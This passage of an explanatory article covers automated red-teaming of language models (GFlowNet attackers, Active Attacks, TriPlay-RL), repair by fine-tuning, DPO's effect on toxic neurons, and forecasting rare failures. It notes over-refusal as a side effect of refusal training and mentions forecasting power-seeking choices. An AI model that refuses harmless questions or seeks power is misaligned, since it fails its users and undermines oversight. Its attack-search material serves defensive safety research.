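Suppose such a neuron has the key (1, 1) and the state is (0.5, 0.3). The dot product is 0.8, so the neuron is active. If small changes in earlier layers move the state to (−0.2, 0.1), the dot product is −0.1 and the neuron adds almost nothing, even though its key and value have not changed.

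Lee and colleagues trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On the 1,199 hardest prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, average toxicity fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose only from 21.7 to 23.3. Training barely changed the weights, and every part of the model, including the 128 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original (1 means the same direction). But the toxic neurons were less active, and when the researchers made seven of them easier to activate, toxicity returned to 0.458.

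That last step changed the model's weights, which someone who only writes prompts can't do. It shows that the model could still produce the toxic text, but not that any prompt would make it do so. A prompt that pushed the internal state back to where it was before training could plausibly have the same effect.

The later paper *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), which Lee also co-wrote, disputes how much of DPO's effect these neurons explain. The study took four models that had not been through DPO and set selected neurons to the activity levels they had after DPO. If DPO worked only by reducing the activity of toxic neurons, this would lower toxicity as much as DPO did. Changing the 256 most toxic neurons achieved 24% of DPO's reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2.5% in Gemma 2 2B.

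The rest came from small shifts across all the neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved the state away from toxicity and the others moved it towards toxicity, leaving a net reduction. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that reduced toxicity into four groups and report that changing all four matches or outperforms DPO. In their figures, the change reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral, but somewhat less in Llama and Gemma.

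Yang and colleagues also found that DPO hardly changed the neurons' values, so it seems to redirect the model rather than erase what it learned. The two studies are compatible on this point, which matters most for a new search. But a developer can't expect to fully detoxify a model by deleting a few toxic neurons, since most of the reduction in toxicity came from elsewhere.

### Searching, repairing and searching again

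If one round of training leaves prompts for a search to find, a developer can use those prompts for the next round:

1. Search for prompts that draw toxic replies.
2. Label the replies, using people or a toxicity scorer, and discard the false alarms.
3. Write a better reply to each remaining prompt and fine-tune the model on these examples.
4. Run a new search on the repaired model.

Step 4 has to be a new search because a model can learn to refuse the old prompts without getting better at anything else. How much the model learns from the old prompts depends on how varied they are. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, the study that introduced GFlowNet attackers, trained six copies of Gemma 2B, each on 1,024 prompts from a different attacker, paired with refusals the model itself had written. The copy trained on the GFlowNet attacker's prompts resisted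 the other reinforcement learning attackers best, and none of the other copies could withstand the GFlowNet attacker.

The results before the repair suggest why. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* reports that ordinary reinforcement learning succeeded with 98% of its prompts on Gemma 2B but 0% on nine of ten other models, because it kept writing nearly the same prompt. A model learns little from training on many near-copies of one prompt. The GFlowNet attacker succeeded with 85% of its prompts on Gemma 2B and with 23% to 77% on the other ten models.

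Kwon and colleagues ran a similar test with their Stable-GFlowNet and three other attackers, including Jailbreak-R1, a larger attacker model trained against eight targets, and Rainbow Teaming, which rewrites prompts to fill a grid of topics and styles. Each column below represents a small Qwen model repaired with one attacker's prompts, and each row gives one attacker's success rates against those models.

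| Attacker | No repair | Repaired: GFlowNet | Repaired: Jailbreak-R1 | Repaired: Rainbow Teaming | Repaired: Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GFlowNet | 93.8% | 4.7% | 19.9% | 64.1% | 0.03% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 7.4% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 4.8% | 0.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 66.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| Stable-GFlowNet | 92.6% | 22.5% | 56.3% | 83.2% | 0.8% |

Rerunning the same search is a poor test of a repair, because every repair in the table works well against the attacker that supplied the prompts. Repairing the model with Rainbow Teaming's prompts cut Rainbow Teaming's success rate from 66% to 2%, but Stable-GFlowNet still succeeded 83% of the time.

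### Repairing the model during the search

In *Active Attacks*, Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025) train an attacker, fine-tune the target model to refuse the prompts the attacker found, and start again with a new attacker, by default for five rounds. Prompts that worked in one round earn little reward in the next, so the new attacker has to find different ones. At the end, they fine-tune the target to refuse prompts from all the rounds. The extra fine-tuning added only 6% to the time needed to train the attacker.

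Averaged over four small chat models and several attackers, the share of attack prompts that drew no harmful reply was 40% without a repair, 91% after a repair with an ordinary GFlowNet's prompts, and 99.7% after a repair with Active Attacks' prompts. Active Attacks succeeded with 31.28% of its prompts against the model repaired with GFlowNet prompts, while the GFlowNet attacker succeeded with 0.07% against the model repaired with Active Attacks. Yun and colleagues present this as a gain of more than 400 times, but the ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the 0.07% figure. If the GFlowNet attacker had succeeded with 0.14% of its prompts, the gain would be half as large and the practical conclusion would be the same.

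The prompts also helped repair other models. Yun and colleagues found them by attacking a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, then used them to fine-tune nine other models with up to 70 billion. These models resisted between 97% and 99% of the attack prompts. With ordinary GFlowNet prompts, the range was 56% to almost 100%. A developer may therefore be able to search for prompts on a small model, which takes less compute, and use them to repair a large one.

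So gains carry over to other search methods when the training prompts are varied enough. But all the attackers in these three studies produce more or less readable text, and none is a gradient-guided optimiser such as GCG, so the results don't establish that the repaired models would resist gibberish prompts. The comparisons in *Learning diverse attacks* and *Active Attacks* also use prompts from attackers that never trained against the finished model. An attacker that could adapt to the repaired model would probably succeed more often, so a success rate of 0.07% is best read as a lower limit. In both studies, a Llama Guard classifier supplied the reward and also graded the repaired Gemma or Qwen model, so harmful replies it missed were neither used to find training prompts nor counted in the results.

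### What the repairs do to usefulness

Yun and colleagues found almost no change in scores on six tests of general ability after detoxification. The Qwen model's score rose slightly on five tests (from 43.2% to 43.6% on MMLU, for example) and fell from 52.5% to 51.9% on the sixth. *Learning diverse attacks* also reports insignificant changes on six such tests.

These tests don't measure over-refusal, an expected side effect of training a model only on refusals. One of the prompts that Active Attacks found is "Is it wrong to dislike someone from a different race?", and a model trained to refuse that question has become less helpful.

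*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this through the reward. It trains three copies of the same Qwen3 model in turn. The attacker rewrites harmful requests to make them more likely to succeed, the defender replies, and the evaluator classifies each reply. The defender's reward is −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a reply that is both safe and helpful. If an attempt at a helpful reply has a probability q of being safe, its expected reward is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which is higher than the reward for refusing whenever q is above 50%. That threshold seems reasonable when the worst outcome is an insult, but too low for requests where a mistake could get somebody killed.

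Over ten rounds, the success rate of attacks on the 14-billion-parameter defender fell on two fixed sets of harmful requests, from 31.5% to 4.6% on JailbreakBench and from 13.9% to 4.4% on AIR-Bench 2024. On four tests of reasoning, coding and following instructions, none of the three sizes of defender lost more than 2.2 percentage points, and some gained as much as 2.6. Tan and colleagues did not directly test whether the defenders refused harmless requests too often, though the reward should discourage this.

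The attacker improved as well. After 16 rounds, the largest version succeeded against an unmodified Qwen3 8B 68% of the time, up from 22%. But Tan and colleagues tested the defender on fixed requests and the attacker on fixed models, so these figures don't show whether the final defender can withstand the final attacker.

Training against a changing defender also kept the attacker's prompts varied. An attacker trained alone with no penalty for repetition scored 0.004 for prompt variety. Adding the penalty raised the score to 0.156, adding the other two roles instead raised it to 0.514, and adding both raised it to 0.588. The attacker trained alone succeeded 98% of the time against a weak Llama-based model but only 0.2% of the time against Llama 3.1 8B, where the full system reached 6.6%.

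The evaluator is the weak point in the smaller versions. By the end of training, it classified 56% of replies correctly with 4 billion parameters and 64% with 8 billion, compared with 98% with 14 billion. These figures may be too high, because Tan and colleagues kept only test examples on which two labelling methods agreed, which probably removed many of the difficult ones. Since the smaller evaluators are wrong more than a third of the time, each round can train the defender on the evaluator's mistakes.

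### Estimating failures too rare to test for

Repeated repair rounds cannot prove that a model has no failures left, so a developer also needs to know how often the remaining failures will occur. Suppose a model fails on one query in a million. The probability that 1,000 test queries all pass is (1 − 0.000001)^1000, or 99.9%, yet the same failure would occur about 1,000 times in a billion real queries. The developer would need about 3 million test queries to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If 1,000 test queries all pass, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% at the 95% confidence level, which would mean 3 million failures in a billion queries.

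*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) gets more information from each query by using its elicitation probability, the chance that a sampled reply shows the behaviour. This probability can be one in ten or one in ten billion, a difference that a single reply can't reveal. If the behaviour is a specific output, one forward pass gives its probability without any sampling.

Let p(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. In this study, Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm roughly follows a power law:

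−log p(n) ≈ C n^(−d)

They fit this curve to the ten riskiest test queries. In the following invented example, the logarithm halves each time n grows tenfold.

| Number of queries (n) | −log₁₀ p(n) | Elicitation probability of the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who sampled one reply to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. Using the elicitation probabilities of the same queries, the developer would predict that the riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce a failure one time in ten.

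Many small risks can also add up. The chance of at least one failure is 1 − Π(1 − p_i), where p_i is the elicitation probability of query i. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 risk, this chance is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this total risk for up to 500,000 queries. From 1,000 test queries, their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20, compared with more than 300 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries. For the riskiest single query, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, and the simpler method did so 72% of the time. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

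Even a forecast that is off by a factor of 20 can separate a failure that users will meet every day from one they may never meet. However, the longest forecasts covered about three orders of magnitude, and going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones takes six. The experiments also concerned dangerous instructions and choices such as seeking power, not toxicity. Forecasts of toxicity would also be limited by the scorer's false alarms, which can easily outnumber failures this rare.

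Jones and colleagues point out that an optimiser can find failures that are too rare to matter in practice, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place or getting stuck. Forecasting avoids the first problem but assumes that future queries will resemble the test queries. Forecasts can also help plan a search. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on many prompts from a cheap attacker model or fewer from an expensive one. The forecasts identified the better option 63% of the time, and 79% when the two options differed by a factor of more than 100.

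The assumption about future queries is most reliable for people who use a model normally. Someone who wants toxic output will change the prompt until it works and can then publish it. A query with a forecast frequency of one in a million may then arrive thousands of times a day.
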